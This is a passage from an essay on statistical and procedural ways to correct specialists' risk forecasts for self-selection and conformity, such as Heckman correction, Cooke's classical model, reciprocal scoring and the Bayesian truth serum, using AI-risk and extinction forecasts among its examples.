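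On the other hand, a new consensus could have spread from a few prominent people, as in a cascade. Several of the most popular memos circulated for the event called for more work on this threat. Attendees upvoted many of them, perhaps because the memos persuaded them or because they already agreed. The new priority also still rests on the assumption that AI will soon be powerful enough to determine who governs, whereas 42% of Field's respondents thought highly advanced AI was too far off to worry about.

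Without an earlier survey that asked the same question, nobody can tell whether individuals changed their minds or different people came. At the next Summit, the organisers could learn more by surveying a random half of the attendees before they see any memos and the rest afterwards. If only the second half favoured the memos' priorities, the memos would be the cause. If both halves did, the attendees might have reached that view themselves or picked it up months earlier from the same authors, so the organisers would also need to ask attendees whom they were deferring to.

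## Methods for correcting specialists' forecasts

Self-selection shifts a whole field's estimates in one direction, while conformity makes its members look more certain than their evidence justifies. A method that reduces one error may not reduce the other. Most methods also need information collected before people join the field or before they hear their colleagues' opinions.

### Statistical correction

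Heckman's method estimates the effect of selection and subtracts it. The analyst starts with everyone who could have entered the field, including those who did not, and uses their known characteristics to predict each person's chance of entering. The analyst then checks whether entrants with a low predicted chance hold different beliefs from those with a high one. If worry draws people in, someone who joined despite a low predicted chance was probably unusually worried. Each entrant's predicted chance gives a value of the ratio $\varphi(z)/q$ from the basic model, and the analyst measures how steeply belief rises with that ratio.

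Suppose a university randomly offers some students a small grant to enter a hazard field and others a large one. With the small grant, 2.5% enter, and the log-odds they assign to the hazard average −1.89 (13%). With the large grant, 10% enter and the average is −2.15 (10%), because the extra money attracts people who are less worried. The inverse Mills ratio, calculated from the share who enter, is 2.34 for the small grant and 1.76 for the large one. The average falls by 0.26 as the ratio falls by 0.58, so each unit of the ratio adds about 0.45 to the entrants' log-odds. If everyone entered, the ratio would be zero and the average would be −1.89 − 0.45 × 2.34, or −2.94. This corresponds to a probability of 5% for the students as a whole, including those who stayed out and were never asked for their estimates.

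The calculation works because the grant affects whether people join the field but not what they believe about the risk. Most other reasons for joining a field affect both. Having a friend in AI safety, for example, makes a person more likely to join and probably more worried as well.

A survey of members alone contains no such variable and no count of the people who stayed out. If one person in forty enters a field and its members' estimates average 13%, the average for the whole population might be 13% (with no selection), 5% (if belief and entry correlate at 0.3) or about 1% (if they correlate at 0.6). The members' answers could have the same average and spread in all three cases. Software will still produce a corrected figure, but that figure depends on assuming that beliefs follow an exact bell curve.

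The correction is imprecise even with good data. Getting 100 students to enter with each size of grant would require about 4,000 small offers and 1,000 large ones, and the margin of error around the corrected estimate of 5% would still run from about 1% to 18%.

Health researchers use the method to estimate how common HIV is, since people who refuse a test may be more likely to have the virus. In place of the grant, they use the interviewer, because some interviewers persuade more people to take the test. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* explains that which interviewer a person meets is plausibly unrelated to whether that person has HIV. In *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models*, Clark and Houle (2014) repeated an earlier analysis of a 2007 survey in Zambia. The tests had found HIV in 12.3%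 of men, and the correction raised the estimate to 20.1%. That figure can't be checked, because nobody knows how many of the untested men had HIV. The correction for men in Zimbabwe was much smaller, from 14.8% to 15.1%.

*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) tested the Heckman correction directly, using a random sample of Norwegian adults whom Statistics Norway had invited to answer questions about work during the Covid lockdown. The invitations offered randomly chosen payments, and government records showed who had a job, whether or not they replied. Before the lockdown, 57% of the whole sample had been employed, compared with 63% of those who replied without payment. The Heckman correction gave 83%, moving the estimate in the wrong direction and making the error more than four times as large.

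The correction failed because there were two kinds of non-participant. People persuaded to reply by a payment were more likely than other participants to have had jobs, so the model predicted that those who still refused were even more likely to have had them. But many people seem never to have seen the invitation, and they were less likely to have had jobs. Dutz and colleagues got a more accurate estimate with a model that treated the two kinds separately and also used the timing of reminder emails. A range calculated without assumptions about the people who didn't reply contained the true figure, but it ran from 30% to 83%.

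Hazard fields probably have the same two kinds of outsiders. Some people have looked at the case for AI risk and found it weak, while others have never heard that anyone is paid to work on it. Larger grants would mainly attract people who found the case weak, and advertising would mainly attract people who didn't know the work existed. An analyst who varied only the size of the grants could therefore repeat the error that the Heckman model produced in Norway.

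*Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* recommends selection models when many people don't take part, their absence probably depends on the outcome, and a plausible selection variable exists. Risk-focused careers meet the first condition and probably the second, but nobody has yet identified a plausible selection variable for them. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) describes a method that needs data only from respondents. This method could help correct for specialists who ignore a survey of their field, but not for people who never became specialists.

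### Recording estimates at entry and exit

Organisations that train or hire specialists could collect much of the missing information by asking every applicant to estimate the probability of the hazard before deciding whom to accept. Applicants who think selectors want worried people might exaggerate, so a third party should collect the answers and keep them from the selectors.

These records would allow the comparisons described earlier, which separate self-selection from the organisation's own choices. People who declined an offer are especially informative because they were good enough to join. If they had given much lower risk estimates than those who accepted, belief would be influencing entry even among equally qualified people.

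An organisation should also ask people for an estimate when they leave. In the earlier example where half of a field's entrants left, the average estimate rose from 13% among all entrants to about 18% among those who stayed. A survey of the leavers would have found an average of about 10%, and averaging the two groups' figures in log-odds would have recovered the original 13%. Former staff often ignore surveys, but an analyst can still use the entry records to compare what leavers and stayers believed when they arrived.

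Surveys of current specialists cannot replace records made when people entered the field. Specialists who have spent ten years on a hazard may not remember how worried they were at the start, and the surveys would miss those who left. A field that began keeping records now would have useful results in several years, but results about long careers would take much longer.

### Weighting specialists by their performance

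People usually consult experts because data are missing, which also makes the experts hard to check. *Expert Elicitation* describes the usual remedy, the "classical model" that Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. The experts answer both the target questions and seed questions from their own field, and the analyst gives more weight to the experts who did well on the seed questions. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best-known method of its kind.

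For each seed question, an expert gives three numbers that, in their judgment, the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, an average of 0.5 true values in every ten questions should fall below the lowest number, 4.5 between the lowest and the middle, 4.5 between the middle and the highest, and 0.5 above the highest. The table gives results for three imaginary experts.

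| | Expected | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values below the 5% number | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Between the 5% and 50% numbers | 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Between the 50% and 95% numbers | 4.5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Above the 95% number | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Calibration score | | 0.68 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| Share of the plausible range that the expert's 90% range covers | | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/4 |
| Information score | | 0.37 | 1.76 | 0.95 |
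| Weight | | 68% | 0 | 32% |

The calibration score is a p-value. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, from a study of invasive fish, defines it as the level at which one would falsely reject the hypothesis that the expert's probabilities were accurate. If $s_i$ is the observed share of true values in each of the four intervals and $p_i$ the expected share, the analyst calculates

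$$2N\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of seed questions. The score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least this large, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. For Ana the result is 1.5 and the score is 0.68. Ben's ranges missed six true values out of ten when they should have missed one, so his score is almost zero.

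The information score, $\sum p_i\ln(p_i/r_i)$, rewards precision, where $r_i$ is the share of the plausible range that interval $i$ covers. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, but is zero if calibration falls below a minimum (0.05 in this example). Ben's narrow ranges earn the highest information score, but his calibration is below the minimum, so he gets no weight. Suppose the experts then put the chance of some accident at 2%, 20% and 10% respectively. A simple average gives 10.7%, while the weighted average gives 4.6%.

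Weighting the experts only partly corrects for self-selection, as Cara's answers show. Eight of the ten true values fell below her middle number, so she tends to guess too high. The model reduces her influence but doesn't lower her estimates. If all three experts had shared her tendency, no set of weights could have removed it. An analyst could instead measure the average error on the seed questions and subtract it from everyone's answers, but this assumes that the error is equally large on the target question.

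With only ten seed questions, two perfectly calibrated experts would get calibration scores that differ by a factor of three or more about a third of the time, by luck alone. If their ranges were equally precise, their weights would differ by the same factor.

Analysts had completed 45 professional studies with the classical model by 2006, and *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke 2016) documents the later ones. Analysts usually test the model by calculating weights from some of a study's seed questions and checking them on the rest. In 26 of 33 studies from after 2006, these performance weights beat equal weights, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at questions of the same kind, but it isn't evidence that weights from seed questions improve answers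 to the target questions, which nobody can check in most studies.

The classical model has also guided decisions in an emergency. After the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began erupting in 1995, the scientists advising the authorities used the model to combine their judgments. They disagreed about what the volcano would do, and officials had to decide which areas to evacuate. The scientists could draw many seed questions from seismic records and earlier eruptions, and they soon learned which of their forecasts were right.

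Weighting specialists by their accuracy on seed questions, whose answers are known or soon will be, is less useful for forecasts of human extinction. A seed question about next year's AI systems tests knowledge of AI and general calibration, but not the ability to judge how a conflict between people and machines would end. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to their views about long-run risk, so weighting them by that accuracy would have changed the risk estimates little.

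The choice of seed questions can also determine which group gets more weight. In the same tournament, questions about AI progress would have favoured the specialists, who gave extinction a higher probability, while questions about climate technology would have favoured the superforecasters. An analyst who picked the seeds after seeing the answers could therefore produce almost any result. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether accuracy over five to eight years predicts long-run views better than short-run accuracy did. One of these questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

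### Collecting estimates before people influence each other

Structured protocols are designed to keep everyone's evidence while limiting conformity. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and anonymously. An organiser then reports the answers and reasons to the group, who may revise their answers. In the first such study, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 in the first round and from 167 to 360 in the last.

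Such convergence is hard to interpret because the experts may have learned from one another's reasons or just moved towards the middle, as the students in Zurich did when they saw other people's guesses. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with a senior colleague, but experts can still be tempted to copy the group.

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each person privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a probability that the truth lies within the range. The group then sees all the answers without names and discusses them, mainly to find out whether people understood the question differently and what evidence they have. Finally, everyone answers again in private, without having to reach a consensus, and the organiser averages the second answers.

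Researchers should publish specialists' answers from both before and after the discussion, so that readers can see how much of the agreement came from it. Even the earlier answers are not fully independent, because the specialists have already read the same papers and would find it hard to ignore other people's opinions if told to. Researchers also have no way to enforce such an instruction.

Booker and colleagues drew up detailed advice after analysing Lugar's survey of weapons specialists. They recommend questioning a random sample of the experts if there are many, and trying to question all of them if there are few. They advise organisers to contact people who don't reply again, check that those who refuse are not all of one type, and put each question only to people who know that subject. Almost everyone on Lugar's panel answered almost every question, although no one could have been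 an expert on all of them.

This advice prevents an organiser from inviting only friends, but even a perfectly representative sample of a field would still reflect who chose to enter it. Part of the advice could also add bias. Booker and colleagues define an expert as someone whose peers recognise them as knowledgeable, and suggest asking an established expert to identify the others. In a field that formed around one view of a hazard, those peers will often recognise people who share that view. An organiser could reduce this problem by also asking critics of the field to name people who know the subject.

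Booker and colleagues recommend that experts state their assumptions and explain how they reached each number. This record is useful against bias, and it shows whether the experts answered the same question and whether they gave their own view or quoted someone else's. Booker and colleagues also cite a pilot study in which experts' answers depended more on how they solved the problem than on shared background, such as where they had studied. If this is generally true, an analyst who wants experts with different errors should look for people who use different methods, not only people from different institutions.

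They suggest asking experts for a best estimate, then a low and a high one, and letting them answer in orders of magnitude if they think that way. A percentage scale suits risks of 10% but makes it awkward to say "one in a million". The format can also change an answer enormously, as experiments on the public's extinction estimates showed. They also recommend several independent studies instead of one, so that disagreements are visible and people don't keep repeating a single figure.

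A final proposal is to ask specialists less about the probability of nuclear, chemical or biological attack and more about mechanisms, such as the most likely path to nuclear war today. Specialists probably know more about mechanisms than about total probabilities, and others can check a mechanism step by step. But a government that must divide money between hazards still needs to estimate how likely each one is. If specialists don't supply a number, an official who knows less will have to guess it.

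### Questions that will not resolve in time

Nobody can reward forecasters this decade for being right about the year 2100. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) points out a further problem with forecasting catastrophes. Money is worthless to a forecaster after a disaster, so someone who expects payment only after the deadline does best to forecast that nothing will happen. This incentive lowers estimates, whereas self-selection usually raises them in a field that studies a danger.

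Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters according to how well they predict other forecasters' answers, which avoids the wait for the actual outcome. The organiser divides people with good forecasting records into two separate teams and pays each person more the closer their answer is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the accurate answer is the natural choice for all of them.

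In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to one of three reward rules. They forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as oil prices and Covid cases. One group could win $100 for being closest to the truth, another for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third by random draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered the forecasters' full ranges, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group predicting the truth.

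This result does not show that the method works for forecasts of catastrophes. Lehmann notes that the participants predicted the forecasts of a separate panel of superforecasters instead of those of another group like their own. If they trusted the panel to be right, predicting its forecasts was almost the same task as predicting the outcomes. The outcomes were also only weeks away, so ordinary information was useful. Specialists who predict one another's estimates of extinction risk may not have a group whose forecasts they all trust.

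Karger and colleagues also had two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimate how 13 government policies would affect American Covid deaths. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. But both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news stories, so some agreement would have appeared even if those sources were wrong. The forecasters' median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, while the official count later reached almost 379,000. They also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though the order in the question was stricter than most real American ones.

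Rewarding forecasters for matching another team's forecast fails when they expect that team to be wrong. A forecaster who thinks the true risk is 1% but expects the other team to say 10% earns more by saying 10%. In an anonymous survey after the Covid exercise, seven of the 19 forecasters who responded admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they said the difference averaged only about 15%.

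Private knowledge creates a similar problem. Lehmann gives the example of labelling a photograph of an Iberian lynx when the prize depends on matching another player's label. A player who recognises the exact species does better to write "lynx". Karger and colleagues reply that useful private knowledge is rare when teams are large. If each person on a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the team will miss it only 0.5% of the time. This calculation assumes that team members search independently, which people in a close-knit field do not.

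Reciprocal scoring, which rewards each team for predicting the other's forecast, can reinforce the bias it is supposed to correct. Two teams drawn from the same self-selected field would share its assumptions, and a member who suspected that the whole field was too worried would lose money by saying so. Drawing one team from specialists and the other from outsiders would at least make each team learn what the other believes.

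In the 2022 tournament, the 20% of experts who best predicted other people's forecasts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1.1%, while the 20% who predicted them worst put it at 32%, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Among superforecasters, the figures were 0.4% and 7%. The paper suggests that people who understand their opponents' arguments plausibly end up with lower estimates.

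The pattern could also come partly from how errors were measured. People tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone who believes the risk is 32% and expects similar answers from others will be about 26 percentage points from the experts' median of 6% and 31 from the superforecasters' 1%. Someone who believes it is 1.1% and likewise expects similar answers will be only five points from the experts' median and almost exactly at the superforecasters'. If the organisers measured errors in percentage points, people with low estimates would tend to score better even if everyone understood their opponents equally badly. Scoring in log-odds would reduce this effect.

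The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards honesty in a different way. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. People earn points for accurate predictions and for choosing a "surprisingly common" answer, meaning one that more people choose than the group predicted. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that 50% of people choose when the average prediction was 25%. The score for choosing an answer is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, which here is ln 2, or about 0.69.

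The truth serum could reveal hidden doubt in a field. Suppose 30% of specialists privately think their hazard is minor, but because few of them say so, specialists predict on average that only 10% do. A doubter who answers honestly scores ln(30/10), or about 1.1, while someone who gives the majority answer scores about −0.25. Honest doubters can expect to score well because people usually treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think, so a doubter expects more doubters than the rest of the group does.

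However, the truth serum's score depends on other people's answers. It rewards an answer for being more common than people predicted, whether or not the answer is right. If one specialist in sixty has discovered that the hazard is minor, and colleagues predicted that 3% would say so, answering honestly lowers that specialist's score by 0.59. The truth serum also does not correct for self-selection, because people who joined a field out of sincere worry will report that worry sincerely.

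The evidence for the truth serum comes mostly from surveys about preferences and behaviour. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) cites a study by Weaver and Prelec in which the serum outperformed a solemn oath to tell the truth. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can verify, including the truth serum and reciprocal scoring, and found the evidence for them limited and generally weak. Many of the methods are so complicated that respondents cannot tell how an answer affects their payment, so the payment gives them no reason to be honest. Lehmann does not yet recommend using the methods in science, policy or business.

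### Recruiting people without a stake

A more direct method is to pay people to study a hazard they would not have chosen. An organiser would choose people at random from a suitable pool, such as recent graduates in medicine, engineering and statistics, offer enough money that most accept, and assign each a hazard at random. Each person would estimate the risk at the start, study the best arguments on both sides for several months, and then record a second estimate before discussing it with anyone. Their pay would not depend on their conclusions, and they would have another job to return to.

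If outsiders put the probability of a hazard at 1% and specialists put it at 10%, a final average near 9% among the recruits would suggest that evidence explains the gap, while one near 1.5% would suggest self-selection. A final average of 3% would mean that studying the hazard closed about half the gap in log-odds. Forty recruits per hazard would give a rough answer. If their estimates averaged 5% with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, the margin of error would run from about 3% to 8%.

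One group should study a hazard whose frequency scientists already know fairly well, such as asteroid impacts, without seeing the published figures. If those recruits also became far too worried, the cause would be spending months studying a catastrophe, and the organiser could allow for this in the other groups.

Nobody has yet paid randomly chosen people to study a risk for a few months and then estimate it. The collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters came closest, but its organisers chose the sceptics partly because they had already resisted the arguments. Random recruitment would avoid that problem but introduce others. People who refuse the offer may differ from those who accept, although randomly varying the payment would help to detect this. Specialists would also have written much of the reading, and a filter like the one Trammell described may have removed the best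 objections before the recruits arrive. The organiser should therefore pay critics to write the opposing case. A few months may also be too short to learn what a specialist knows, and an experienced virologist's estimate could be better than a recruit's for reasons that no reading list can convey.

### Correcting too far

Every correction risks discounting what specialists know. Toxicologists are less worried about chemicals than the public is, partly because they understand how harm depends on dose. Moving their estimates towards the public's would remove some of the effect of their employers and of who joins the profession, but it would also remove some of the effect of their expertise.

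Correcting specialists' forecasts for suspected bias can make them less accurate, as the tournament's four questions about AI progress show. The specialists' average probability was about 25%, and the superforecasters' was 10%. Moving the specialists' average halfway to the superforecasters' in log-odds would have lowered it to 16%. All four outcomes happened, so the corrected forecast would have been even further off than the specialists' original one.

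Applying several corrections can also remove the same error more than once. Suppose selection has doubled the odds in a field's estimate of 10%, so that the right figure is 5.3%. An analyst halves the odds to allow for self-selection, halves them again because the hazard ranked first on a list of noisy estimates, and halves them a third time to bring the field closer to outside forecasters. The result is 1.4%. Each step might be reasonable alone, but the outside forecasters disagreed with the specialists partly because of the selection that the first step had already corrected for.

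An analyst who is unsure how large the bias is should average the probabilities that the possible corrections produce, not the corrections themselves. Suppose it is equally likely that the specialists' estimate of 10% is right and that their odds are ten times too high, which would make the true risk 1.1%. Averaging the corrections in log-odds gives 3.4%, but expected losses should be calculated from the average of the two probabilities, about 5.5%. Uncertainty about the size of the bias therefore justifies a smaller reduction than the log-odds average suggests. An analyst who cannot measure the bias at all can publish the specialists' original figure beside the corrected one and state the assumption that connects them, so that readers with better information can undo the correction.
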